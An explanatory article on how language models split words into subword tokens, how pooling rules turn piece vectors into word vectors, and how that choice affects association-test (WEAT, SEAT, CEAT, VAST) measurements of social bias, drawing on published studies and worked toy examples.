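# Building word vectors from subword tokens, and what the choice does to measured bias

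## What happens when a language model splits a word, and how do association tests measure bias?

In subword tokenization, a language model's tokenizer splits text into units from a fixed vocabulary, some of them whole words and others fragments such as "ing" or "pre". The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures social bias in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words in a model. Researchers use it to check, for example, whether the vectors for one group's first names are closer to those for pleasant words than the vectors for another group's names are. WEAT was developed when every word had exactly one vector. In later models, a word that the tokenizer splits has several, so researchers must decide how to make one vector from them before running the test.

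Most of the direct evidence on that decision comes from BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, which were released between 2018 and 2022. This is partly because researchers can access these models' internal vectors. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders cannot do this for most large models, especially closed ones, so researchers judge those models by their responses to prompts instead.

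### How a tokenizer splits a word

Subword tokenization is a compromise between splitting text into characters and splitting it into words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares these options using the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters produces 36 units, and such sequences get very long. Word-level tokenization produces only 7, but it needs a huge vocabulary and has no entry for a word that first appears after training. A subword vocabulary includes both common words and single characters, so the tokenizer can always spell out a rare word from smaller parts.

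GPT-2 builds its subword vocabulary with Byte Pair Encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. BERT uses WordPiece, which works similarly, but *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) explains that it chooses units by how much they raise the likelihood of the training text rather than by frequency.

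BERT's tokenizer splits words using a fixed vocabulary. It finds the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the rest. *Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction using Enhanced Table Filling* (2020) gives the example of the surname "Johanson", which is split into "Johan" and "##son". The two hash signs mark every piece after the first, so "##son" and the word "son" are separate vocabulary entries with different vectors.

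"Johanson" is a split word, and its parts are called subword tokens, or pieces. A word with its own vocabulary entry is a single-token word. The procedure splits words based on the statistics of the training text, without using meaning or grammar. Frequent names therefore tend to stay whole and rare ones tend to be split, so splitting may be more common for names from some social groups than others.

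### From pieces to vectors

The model first looks up a stored vector for each piece and adds a second vector that encodes the piece's position in the text. The sums then pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every piece. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023) reports that, of BERT's two standard sizes, the base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the large version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. One occurrence of "Johanson" in the base version therefore produces 24 layer vectors, 12 for each piece. Bias studies usually take only the top layer, which still leaves two vectors for the word.

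These are contextual vectors: the same piece gets different numbers in different sentences. The mechanism responsible is attention. For the token it is updating, the model computes a query vector $q$. For every token $t$ in the available context it computes a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

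$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}})}, \qquad \tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d_{\text{attn}}$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1, so a token with a large weight contributes most to the new vector.

The context a token can use depends on the type of model. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every token can draw on the whole sequence. In a causal model such as GPT-2, OPT or BLOOM, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In Phuong and Hutter's description, the causal version replaces the match score of every later token with minus infinity before computing the weights, which makes the weights of those later tokens exactly zero. The restriction applies at every layer, so adding layers doesn't remove it.

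When a name is split into "Johan" and "##son", BERT's vector for "Johan" can include information from the "##son" that follows. A causal model that split the name at the same place would produce the same vector for "Johan" whatever came next, and only the vector for the last piece could reflect the whole name.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, and replaced reaction times with distances between word vectors. Their vectors came from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector based on which words occur near it. The version they used had 2.2 million entries, each a vector of 300 numbers. They chose such a large vocabulary partly to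 include even fairly uncommon names, and every name they tested had its own vector, so none needed splitting.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

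A test needs four word lists. The target words $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two groups or concepts under comparison, and the two lists are equally long. The attribute words $A$ and $B$ stand for the qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word $w$ gets an association score, its mean similarity to $A$ minus its mean similarity to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

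Write $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ for the average association scores of the two target lists, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of all the scores together. The effect size $d$ is the gap between the two averages, in units of that standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar s_X - \bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

A positive $d$ means that $X$ leans towards $A$ more than $Y$ does. The value of $d$ cannot exceed 2 because the gap between the groups also increases the standard deviation in its denominator.

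The permutation test then asks how easily chance could produce such a gap. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal halves $(X_i, Y_i)$ in every possible way, and for each division $i$ subtracts the summed scores of the second half from those of the first. Call the result $D_i$, and call the same difference for the real lists $D$. The p-value is the share of divisions in which $D_i$ beats $D$:

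$$p = \Pr_i\left[D_i > D\right]$$

A toy example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Let $X$ be "rose" and "lily", let $Y$ be "bee" and "fly", and suppose all four are single tokens. Let $A$ contain only "love", with the vector (1, 0), and $B$ only "death", with the vector (0, 1).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "death" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
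| rose | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| lily | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| bee | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| fly | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.10, a gap of 0.54. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.327, so $d$ = 0.54 / 0.327 = 1.65. (Software that divides by three rather than four when it computes the standard deviation gives 1.43.) This is well above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect.

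The p-value is less impressive. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, and the real division has the highest summed difference, 1.08. Under the strict inequality above, $p$ is 0. If ties count, the real division is also compared with itself, and $p$ is 1/6, or about 0.17. The same choice arises outside this toy example. Husse and Spitz, in *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a comparison of WEAT's descendants, note that later code adopted the more conservative version, which counts ties. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. With eight words on each side there are 12,870 divisions, so $p$ can be as low as 1/12,870 even when ties count.

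Caliskan and colleagues compared eight male names (including John, Paul and Mike) with eight female names (including Amy, Joan and Lisa) on career and family words. They found an effect size of $d$ = 1.81, with $p$ below 0.001, but cautioned that these figures do not mean what they would in psychology, since the "subjects" here are words and not people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, so it is safer to compare effect sizes with one another than to take any one at face value.

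### Carrying the test over to contextual models

WEAT requires a single vector for each word, but BERT produces a different vector for "Amy" in every sentence. A researcher therefore has to supply the sentences and decide what to extract from the model. Three adaptations of WEAT do this in different ways, but all keep its formula for $d$.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts each word into bland template sentences such as "This is Katie." and compares vectors for whole sentences. Husse and Spitz call this test s-SEAT. For BERT, the sentence vector is the top-layer vector of a special marker at the front of the input. For GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, it is the vector of the last token. BERT showed a strongly significant association of gender with maths and arts ($p$ about 0.00001) but none with science and arts ($p$ = 0.14), although the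 two tests use lists of the same size and target nearly the same stereotype. May and colleagues took this as a sign that the templates may not be as neutral as they look, or that cosine similarity suits these vectors badly. Scores also differed between studies. For male and female names with career and family, Husse and Spitz got 1.05 from BERT where the earlier figure was −0.34. They attributed such differences to a cleaned-up set of templates and a different variant of the model.

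w-SEAT keeps the templates and changes what comes out. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, argued that a sentence vector mixes the word of interest with everything around it and can hide a bias, so they took the contextual vector of the word itself. The choice matters a great deal. On the career and family test, the base version of BERT scored −0.74 with sentence vectors and +0.67 with word vectors. Of 93 cases in which at least one of the two methods found a significant effect, 34 appeared only with word vectors, 24 only with sentence vectors and 35 with both. (That count includes some results for ELMo, an older model, and Husse and Spitz later traced ELMo's odd scores in both studies to a coding error.) So neither kind of vector simply picks up everything the other does and more.

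CEAT, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, drops the templates. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, collected real sentences containing each test word from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. They then drew one sentence at random for every word, took the word's vector from it, and computed an ordinary WEAT effect size $ES_i$ from that draw. They repeated this up to $N$ = 10,000 times and combined the results with a random-effects model, a tool from medical and psychological meta-analysis for pooling studies whose true effects may differ:

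$$CES = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,ES_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

$V_i$ is the variance of the association scores within draw $i$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the estimated variance of the effect from one draw to the next. Noisier draws count for less. The two-sided p-value is found by dividing the combined effect size, $CES$, by its standard error, $\sqrt{1/\sum v_i}$, and comparing the result with a normal curve. This p-value deserves little weight, and the effect size is the better measure, because the standard error shrinks as $N$ grows and the researcher picks $N$. Even a trivial effect becomes "significant" when $N is large enough. For example, one of the tests of racial bias in BERT has a combined effect of 0.07 and a p-value below $10^{-30}$. When Guo and Caliskan reran their tests with 1,000 draws, every effect size changed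 by less than 0.1, but five results lost their significance. Guo and Caliskan could not include GPT-3 because its interface did not return the vectors.

A clearly positive score on any of these tests shows that, for the chosen words and contexts, a model's vectors place one group nearer than the other to one set of attributes. The model may still treat the two groups the same when someone uses it, and, as May and colleagues insist, a model that scores near zero may still be biased.

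### One word, several vectors

Every formula above contains the term $\cos(w,a)$, the cosine similarity of two vectors. A single-token word has one vector in a given sentence and at a given layer, but "Johanson" has two, and WEAT's definition doesn't specify which to use. Both target and attribute words can be split. If a target word has two pieces and an attribute word has three, there are six possible cosines, but the formula takes only one.

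s-SEAT avoids the question by taking one vector for the whole sentence, however many pieces the words in it have. w-SEAT and CEAT cannot avoid it. They need a pooling rule, a procedure that turns the vectors of a word's pieces into one word vector, and in practice researchers either average the pieces or keep only the first or the last.

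## How is one word vector made from several pieces?

Pooling comes at the end of a short procedure, and most of the earlier steps can change the result too. This is how it goes for "Johanson" in the template sentence "This is Johanson.", using the base version of BERT:

1. Put the word in some text. w-SEAT uses templates. CEAT uses Reddit comments and, according to Husse and Spitz, keeps only four words on each side of the test word. Some studies give the model the bare word with nothing around it.
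2. Tokenize the text. BERT's tokenizer adds a marker at each end, so this sentence becomes seven tokens: an opening marker, "This", "is", "Johan", "##son", the full stop and a closing marker.
3. Find the tokens that belong to the word. Counting from 0, "Johan" is at position 3 and "##son" at position 4. The safest method is to have the tokenizer report which characters each token covers, and to keep the tokens that fall inside the word.
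4. Run the model and pick a layer, usually the top one.
5. Read out the vectors at the chosen positions. Here there are two, each with 768 numbers.
6. Pool them into a single vector of 768 numbers.

Step 4 can also involve averaging. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), a survey of bias measures for language models, describes a variant that averages over both a word's pieces and the model's first four layers. The order of the two averages doesn't affect the result.

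### The pooling rules

Suppose a word has $m$ pieces, and the model gives them the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$ in reading order. First-token, last-token and average pooling produce these word vectors:

$$e_{\text{first}} = h_1, \qquad e_{\text{last}} = h_m, \qquad e_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

A single-token word has $m = 1$, so all three rules return $h_1$. The choice of rule therefore changes only the vectors of split words.

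Researchers can combine the pieces in other ways, though bias studies rarely use them. The table applies eight rules to "Johanson", using invented two-dimensional vectors of (4, −1) for "Johan" and (0, 3) for "##son".

| Rule | How it works | Word vector |
|---|---|---|
| First-token | Keep the first piece | (4, −1) |
| Last-token | Keep the last piece | (0, 3) |
| Average | Weight all pieces equally | (2, 1) |
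| Maximum | Take the largest value in each position of the vectors | (4, 3) |
| Length-weighted average | Weight each piece by its number of letters, here 5/8 and 3/8 | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Longest piece | Keep the piece with the most letters | (4, −1) |
| Rarity-weighted average | Give rarer pieces more weight, here 3/4 and 1/4 | (3, 0) |
| Learned attention | Let a trained query vector set the weights, here 0.98 and 0.02 | (3.93, −0.93) |

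Unlike the other methods, maximum pooling can produce a vector that is not a weighted average of the pieces. For example, it combines (4, −1) and (0, 3) into (4, 3).

The last two rules in the table come from Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*. Event detection means finding the words in a text that report an event, such as "attacked". For the rarity-weighted rule, Agarwal and colleagues count the number of words $n_j$ in a corpus that contain piece $j$, out of $|W|$ words in all. They take the logarithm of $|W|/n_j$ as the piece's score, and then turn the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that attention uses. With natural logarithms the exponential undoes the logarithm, which leaves something simpler than it first looks:

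$$a_j = \frac{1/n_j}{\sum_k 1/n_k}$$

A piece that occurs in three times as many words as another gets a third as much weight. In the table, "##son" is assumed to occur in three times as many words as "Johan".

Learned attention replaces the word counts with a query vector $v$:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(v \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(v \cdot h_k)}, \qquad e_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j h_j$$

The table uses $v$ = (1, 0). In practice the system learns $v$ from examples with known answers, along with the rest of the event detector. This is a problem for a bias study, because an association test has no correct answers to learn from. The researcher would have to take $v$ from a system trained for another task, and it would then give more weight to whichever pieces mattered for that task.

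### Errors that change the vector without warning

Every position in the model's output holds a vector of the same size, so code that reads the wrong position runs normally and produces a plausible bias score.

BERT's input has a marker at each end. The opening marker is at position 0, so code that treats position 0 as the word's first piece gets the vector that May and colleagues used for the whole sentence. Averaging every position includes both markers, which make up two of the three vectors for a bare single-token word and two of the four for a two-piece word. The markers' share of the average therefore depends on how many pieces the word has, which is unrelated to its meaning. The position of the first piece also varies between models, because by default GPT-2's tokenizer adds no markers and OPT's adds one at the front.

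In GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, a token can include the space before a word, so the tokenizer treats "Amy" at the start of "Amy is here." and "Amy" in "This is Amy." as different strings. A name that is a single token after a space may be two or three tokens without one. Tan and Celis used templates with names in both positions, so in GPT-2 the same name could be split in some sentences and whole in others. A tool that passes bare words to such a model measures only the form without the space. Code that tokenizes a name by itself and then searches a sentence for the same tokens can miss the name when it follows a space. BERT's tokenizer discards spaces, so it avoids these problems.

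BERT comes in a cased version, which keeps capital letters, and an uncased version, which converts everything to lower case first. Tan and Celis used cased versions, as did Guo and Caliskan. A cased tokenizer treats "Katie" and "katie" as unrelated strings, so lowercasing a word list can change how every name on it splits. Typing errors can also change how a word splits. The word lists that Husse and Spitz print include "KAtie" among the female names and "sucessful" among the attributes. If the data files have the same spellings, even a tokenizer with entries for "Katie" and "successful" would almost certainly split the misspelled versions into fragments, and first-token pooling would keep only the first fragment of each.

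Hyphenated words are a problem in BERT because its tokenizer splits text at punctuation before dividing words into subwords. It splits "fried-chicken", an attribute in a test of stereotypes about African American women, into "fried", a hyphen and "chicken". None of these begins with the two hash signs that mark a continuation, so code that uses these signs to find the end of a word would stop at "fried". Guo and Caliskan shortened the item to "chicken". Husse and Spitz kept "fried-chicken", got the opposite sign on two tests with GPT-2, and attributed the difference to the shortening. But the two studies also pooled differently, so the shortening may not fully explain the difference.

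The problem is worst for phrases. Husse and Spitz test for disability bias by comparing 23 recommended ways of referring to people, such as "a deaf person", with 23 that guidelines advise against, such as "a slow learner". Of these 46 phrases, 41 begin with "a", four with "an" and one with "the". If the code treats a whole phrase as the word, first-token pooling returns the vector of the article. In a causal model, later words cannot affect that vector, so all 41 phrases that begin with "a" would get the same one within a given template, and any bias score would come from the other five. Last-token pooling returns the vector for "person" for 13 of the discouraged phrases but only four of the recommended ones, so the score would partly reflect how the phrases are built. Averaging includes the informative words but dilutes them with "a", "person", "who" and "is". Husse and Spitz concede that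 nobody has clearly established how to use multi-word items in these tests.

A coding error of this type caused ELMo's odd scores in two published studies. The function that May and colleagues used to get vectors from ELMo takes a list of tokens, but their code passed it the sentence as a single string, so it treated every character as a token. Tan and Celis built on that code and inherited the error. On the test of male and female names with career and family, the published sentence-level score for ELMo was −0.38. Husse and Spitz, using the correct input, got 1.38.

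### Which bias study used which rule

The last column of this table shows how Husse and Spitz say each earlier test handled split words. Their description does not match the original papers.

| Test | Vector used, according to the original paper | Vector used, according to the later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| s-SEAT | Opening marker (BERT) or last token of the sentence (GPT) | First piece |
| w-SEAT | First piece | Last piece |
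| CEAT | Last piece | First piece |

Husse and Spitz appear to have swapped the rules for w-SEAT and CEAT. For w-SEAT, Tan and Celis write in their appendix that when the tokenizer splits a word, they use the vector for its start in BERT, GPT and GPT-2. For CEAT, Guo and Caliskan write that they use the last piece in the same three models. Husse and Spitz's description of s-SEAT is only loosely right, because BERT's opening marker is the first token of the input but isn't a piece of any word.

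Two later works agree with the original paper about w-SEAT. Delobelle and colleagues list Tan and Celis as using the first piece, and so does *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024), which describes software from a European project on bias in hiring. The second work is weaker evidence because it cites the Delobelle survey and may have relied on it. The ELMo error also shows that code does not always do what its authors think. Still, a paper's explicit account of its own method is better evidence than someone else's one-line summary.

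The mix-up affects comparisons with the earlier studies, but it does not invalidate the scores that Husse and Spitz report for each rule, because they ran all three rules themselves. They average the pieces unless they say otherwise, so their main replication table compares averaged vectors with Tan and Celis's first-piece vectors and Guo and Caliskan's last-piece vectors. A fairer check would also use the same rule as each earlier study.

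Delobelle and colleagues compared six ways of getting a vector from BERT:

- the opening marker, with the word in a template;
- the opening marker, with the bare word;
- the average of the pieces, with the word in a template;
- the average of the pieces, with the bare word;
- the first piece, with the word in a template;
- the average over pieces and the first four layers, with the bare word.

Bias scores from the two marker methods correlated only weakly with those from the other methods. The BIAS Detection Framework offers three of these vectors for BERT and the closely related RoBERTa: the opening marker, the first piece and the average. It can take them from bare words or from templates.

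Neither list includes the last piece. The omission is understandable for bidirectional models, but the framework therefore has no built-in option for repeating Guo and Caliskan's procedure. Anyone who extends it to causal models would need to add one.

In FairLangProc, a Python library of fairness measures, the WEAT code passes each bare word to the tokenizer, and the user writes the function that picks a vector from the output. A ready-made function for BERT is also included, but it takes the vector at position 0, which is the opening marker rather than the word's first piece. To compute effect size, FairLangProc divides by the spread of individual cosine differences within each list, whereas WEAT divides by the spread of the words' association scores. The library's results therefore aren't on the same scale as published effect sizes, whichever vector the user picks.

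### Where the conventions come from

First-token pooling comes from tasks in which a system has to label every word. In the 2018 paper that introduced BERT, its developers tested the model on named-entity recognition, which means marking the words that name people, places or organizations. They gave the classifier the vector of each word's first piece and made no prediction for the other pieces. Every word has exactly one first piece, so the labels and vectors line up without any arithmetic. Agarwal and colleagues call this the canonical approach. They note that earlier event-detection systems typically used it, and that Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of language models, uses it to benchmark labelling tasks. Tan and Celis ran BERT and GPT-2 from that library and also used the first piece's vector, but gave no reason.

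Success at labelling is weak evidence for using the first piece's vector in a bias test. Researchers usually train the model further on the labelling task, which can change that vector so that it holds the information the classifier uses. An association test is run on vectors from a model without this training.

A linguistic argument also favors the first piece, but it depends on the language. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of "attacked", which one multilingual tokenizer splits into "attack" and "ed", so the first piece has most of the meaning. The same tokenizer splits an Arabic word for "and he attacked" into pieces meaning "and" and "he attacked", so the last piece is the useful one. Personal names, which make up many of the target lists in bias tests, fit neither pattern. The tokenizer splits them by frequency, and "Johan" is not the stem of "Johanson" the way "attack" is of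 "attacked".

Guo and Caliskan used the last piece's vector for GPT and GPT-2 because these models are causal, so only that vector can contain information from the entire word. That reasoning doesn't apply to a bidirectional model such as BERT, where they said they used the last piece "for consistency". Husse and Spitz also wanted consistency, but across tests that had followed different rules, so they averaged the pieces' vectors as a compromise.

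## What does each piece of a split word know about the whole word?

A short argument shows exactly what first-token pooling loses in a causal model. Let $h_t^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the input vectors. Attention reaches only backwards, so each layer computes

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

If two texts have the same tokens up to and including position $t$, their input vectors match there, so their layer-1 vectors match too, and so on through every layer. So when two names begin with the same piece and come after the same words, that piece has the same vector in both texts at every layer. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) make the same point about sentences in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. When two sentences begin the same way, a causal model's vectors for the shared part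 are identical "by construction".

### Two names with the same first piece

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Layla", which one tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". Suppose, for illustration, that the same tokenizer splits "Lloyd" into "L" and "loyd". The sentences "This is Layla." and "This is Lloyd." are then the same up to and including "L".

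The table uses invented two-dimensional vectors: (4, 4) for "L", (3, 1) for "ay", (5, 1) for "la" and (0, 4) for "loyd".

| Rule | Layla | Lloyd | Cosine between the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 1.00 |
| Average | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 0.80 |
| Last-token | (5, 1) | (0, 4) | 0.20 |

First-token pooling gives a woman's name and a man's name the same vector, and therefore the same association score for any attribute words. Averaging separates them, but the shared vector for "L" still makes up a third of one average and half of the other, which pulls the names together. Only last-token pooling leaves the shared vector out. (The vectors for "la" and "loyd" can still contain information from "L", because attention passes it forward.)

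The first-piece vectors match only if the preceding text also matches. w-SEAT's templates ensure that it does, but CEAT uses Reddit comments, so its two "L" vectors would usually differ. The rest of each name would still have no effect on them, so any consistent difference between "Layla" and "Lloyd" would come from what people tend to write before each name.

The argument does not hold for BERT, because each piece can attend to later pieces from the first layer onwards. The first piece's vector can therefore include information about the rest of the name, but how much it includes depends on what BERT learned in training.

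Springer and colleagues get around the restriction in causal models by giving the model the same text twice and taking the vectors from the second copy, where even the early tokens can draw on the whole first copy. They tested this on Mistral-7B by comparing each query with two sentences that shared its first half. One sentence then paraphrased the query's second half, and the other said something different. Even when they averaged only over the shared first half, the second-copy vectors usually placed the paraphrase closer to the query. They tested sentences rather than single words, but the same mechanism would let the "L" in a second "Layla" draw on the complete name.

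### How well GPT-2's vectors capture pleasantness

The direction of attention limits what a vector can contain, but it doesn't determine how much of a word's meaning the vector does contain. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured one part of that meaning, valence (how pleasant people find a word), with the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (*VAST*). They mainly studied the 12-layer version of GPT-2.

They started from a list of 13,915 English words that online workers had rated for pleasantness. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 5,494 of these, or 39%. Wolfe and Caliskan drew an equal number at random from the 8,421 single-token words and placed every word in a randomly chosen Reddit context. They then compared each word's vector with the pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$ from WEAT, using a one-word version of the effect size:

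$$v(w) = \frac{s(w,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{x \in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The VAST score is the Pearson correlation between $v(w)$ and the human ratings. A score of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation between the model's associations and people's judgments, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Only single-token attribute words were used, so that splitting would not affect the result, which left 23 on each side. For the split words, the score was computed at every layer with first-token, last-token, average and maximum pooling.

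Single-token words scored highest at layer 0, with a correlation of .70. Layer 0 holds the input vectors, before any attention, so GPT-2 stores much of a common word's pleasantness in its input vector. Split words peaked at layer 8, with a correlation of .46. At these peaks, the model's associations account for about half of the variation in ratings for single-token words (.70² = .49) and about a fifth for split words (.46² = .21).

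Last-token pooling beat averaging. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the first and middle pieces contain incomplete information about the word, as one would expect from the direction of attention. XLNet, also from 2019, showed a similar pattern, with .72 at layer 0 for single-token words and a peak of .45 at layer 5 for split words. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, note that XLNet's training lets it learn from context on both sides, so it is a less clean test of the left-to-right argument than GPT-2.

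The gap between .70 and .46 is hard to interpret because Wolfe and Caliskan did not control for word frequency. Tokenizers split rare words, and a model has less text to learn their meanings from, so split words might have scored lower even with their own vocabulary entries. Frequency can't explain why last-token pooling beat averaging, though, since both rules were applied to the same 5,494 words. That result is more reliable for anyone choosing a rule, although it covers ordinary dictionary words and not the names used in many bias tests.

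### A few large numbers hide meaning in the top layer

Bias studies usually take their vectors from the top layer, which in GPT-2 causes a problem that no pooling rule fixes. Wolfe and Caliskan found that eight of the 768 numbers in a top-layer vector account for more than 80% of its length. They cite Kawin Ethayarajh's finding that any two vectors in this layer have a cosine similarity above .99.

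For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but without the first number, the remainders, 1 and −1, point in opposite directions. If the word's meaning is in the second number, cosine similarity barely reflects it.

To remove the large shared part, Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the average vector $\mu$ and then removed the principal components $p_1, \dots, p_8$, the eight directions along which the vectors varied most:

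$$h' = (h - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(p_i \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,p_i$$

They tried this in four kinds of context, using a shorter list of 399 words that college students had rated for pleasantness. In one kind, each word appeared in a sentence that matched its rating, such as "It is very pleasant to think of" followed by a pleasant word. In another, the sentence contradicted the rating.

| Context | Top-layer score before removal | After removal |
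|---|---|---|
| Random Reddit text | .17 | .58 |
| "This is" plus the word | .32 | .76 |
| Sentence that fits the word | .42 | .85 |
| Sentence that clashes with the word | .14 | .54 |

The top layer held information about pleasantness all along, but cosine similarity could not detect it. That layer also encoded context, since the score after removal still depended heavily on whether the sentence fitted the word. At layer 8, the random, neutral and clashing contexts gave scores within .01 of one another, so the vectors there mostly reflect the word itself. By layer 11, the score had fallen to .55 in the clashing context but was still .76 in the neutral one. The drop to .32 in the neutral context therefore happens between layer 11 and the top layer.

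GPT-2 seems to use the large components for its main task, predicting the next word. Wolfe and Caliskan used them to predict a word's part of speech from the previous word's vector, and eight large components did slightly better than all the other components combined.

Wolfe and Caliskan then ran ten WEAT tests on GPT-2's top layer before and after removing eight components. One test compared flowers with insects, another compared instruments with weapons, and the rest covered race (three tests), gender (three), disease and age. In eight of the ten, the effect size moved further in the stereotypical direction after the removal. A study that uses the top layer without removing these components could therefore report little bias because its measure is insensitive. But some effect sizes, especially for names, changed with the number of components removed, and WEAT has no rule for choosing that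 number.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a classifier to find the direction in a model's vector space that best separates pleasant from unpleasant words, then measured each word along that direction, without removing anything. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model built to resemble GPT-3, the correlation with human ratings rose from .56 with cosine similarity to .81 with the learned direction. They found similar improvements in four other models.

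### How a model puts a word back together

VAST showed that split words peak several layers up. Later work on larger models explains much of what happens in the layers before that, a process researchers call detokenization.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, worked mainly with Llama2-7B, a causal model with 32 layers. They first made nonsense words by mixing up the pieces of real words, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell real words from nonsense words using the vector of a single piece. The classifier was right up to 89% of the time with the last piece, but only 61% of the time with the second-to-last piece of longer words, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the signal was therefore lost when the vector lacked information from just the last piece.

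They then tested whether the last piece's vector represents the whole word. They gave the model the instruction "Repeat this word twice", with that one vector in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word correctly in 64% of cases. Across all layers, 77.4% of split words came out correctly at least once. The other 22.6% never did, so the whole word can't always be recovered even from the last piece.

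The assembly has two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece gives a lot of attention weight to the pieces before it, and that weight then falls by up to 90%. The feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time, then supplies a vector for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleting the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. The share of words they could recover from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs made almost no difference. GPT-2 also appears to be capable of the attention stage. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined only its first-layer attention weights, without running any text through the model, and found support for joining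 pieces and a preference for nearby tokens.

The vector at a split word's last piece loses information about that piece in a model's early layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recover the current token and the ones before it from a single vector in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of split words and multi-token names. For names, they also checked the earlier pieces and found no such drop. This suggests that with last-token pooling, the vector for a familiar name like "Johanson" probably wouldn't mostly represent "son" after the first few layers of these models. The study doesn't settle what happens with made-up places or people who are not famous.

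The pieces in the middle can be misleading. Mehta and colleagues used Kaplan's method to follow "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", through the layers. They could read out "Lay" at the second piece after the first layer, and the full name at the last piece in the fifth. Average pooling would therefore equally weight a vector for "L", one that at some layers stands for "Lay", and one for "Layla". "Lay" is an English verb whose associations are unrelated to the name.

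In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how twelve models from eight families assemble words from pieces. They took words that have their own vocabulary entry, split them into pieces, and measured the cosine between the last piece's vector and the intact word's vector near the top of the model. How well the last piece matched the whole word varied a lot from word to word. In Llama2-7B, "folder" and "food" can both begin with the piece "fo", but "folder" scored 0.94 and "food" only 0.51. First-token pooling would not help here, because the two words have the same first-piece vector.

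A sensible-looking split can also fail. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same next words as it did for the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The first piece, "advance", would have been the better choice.

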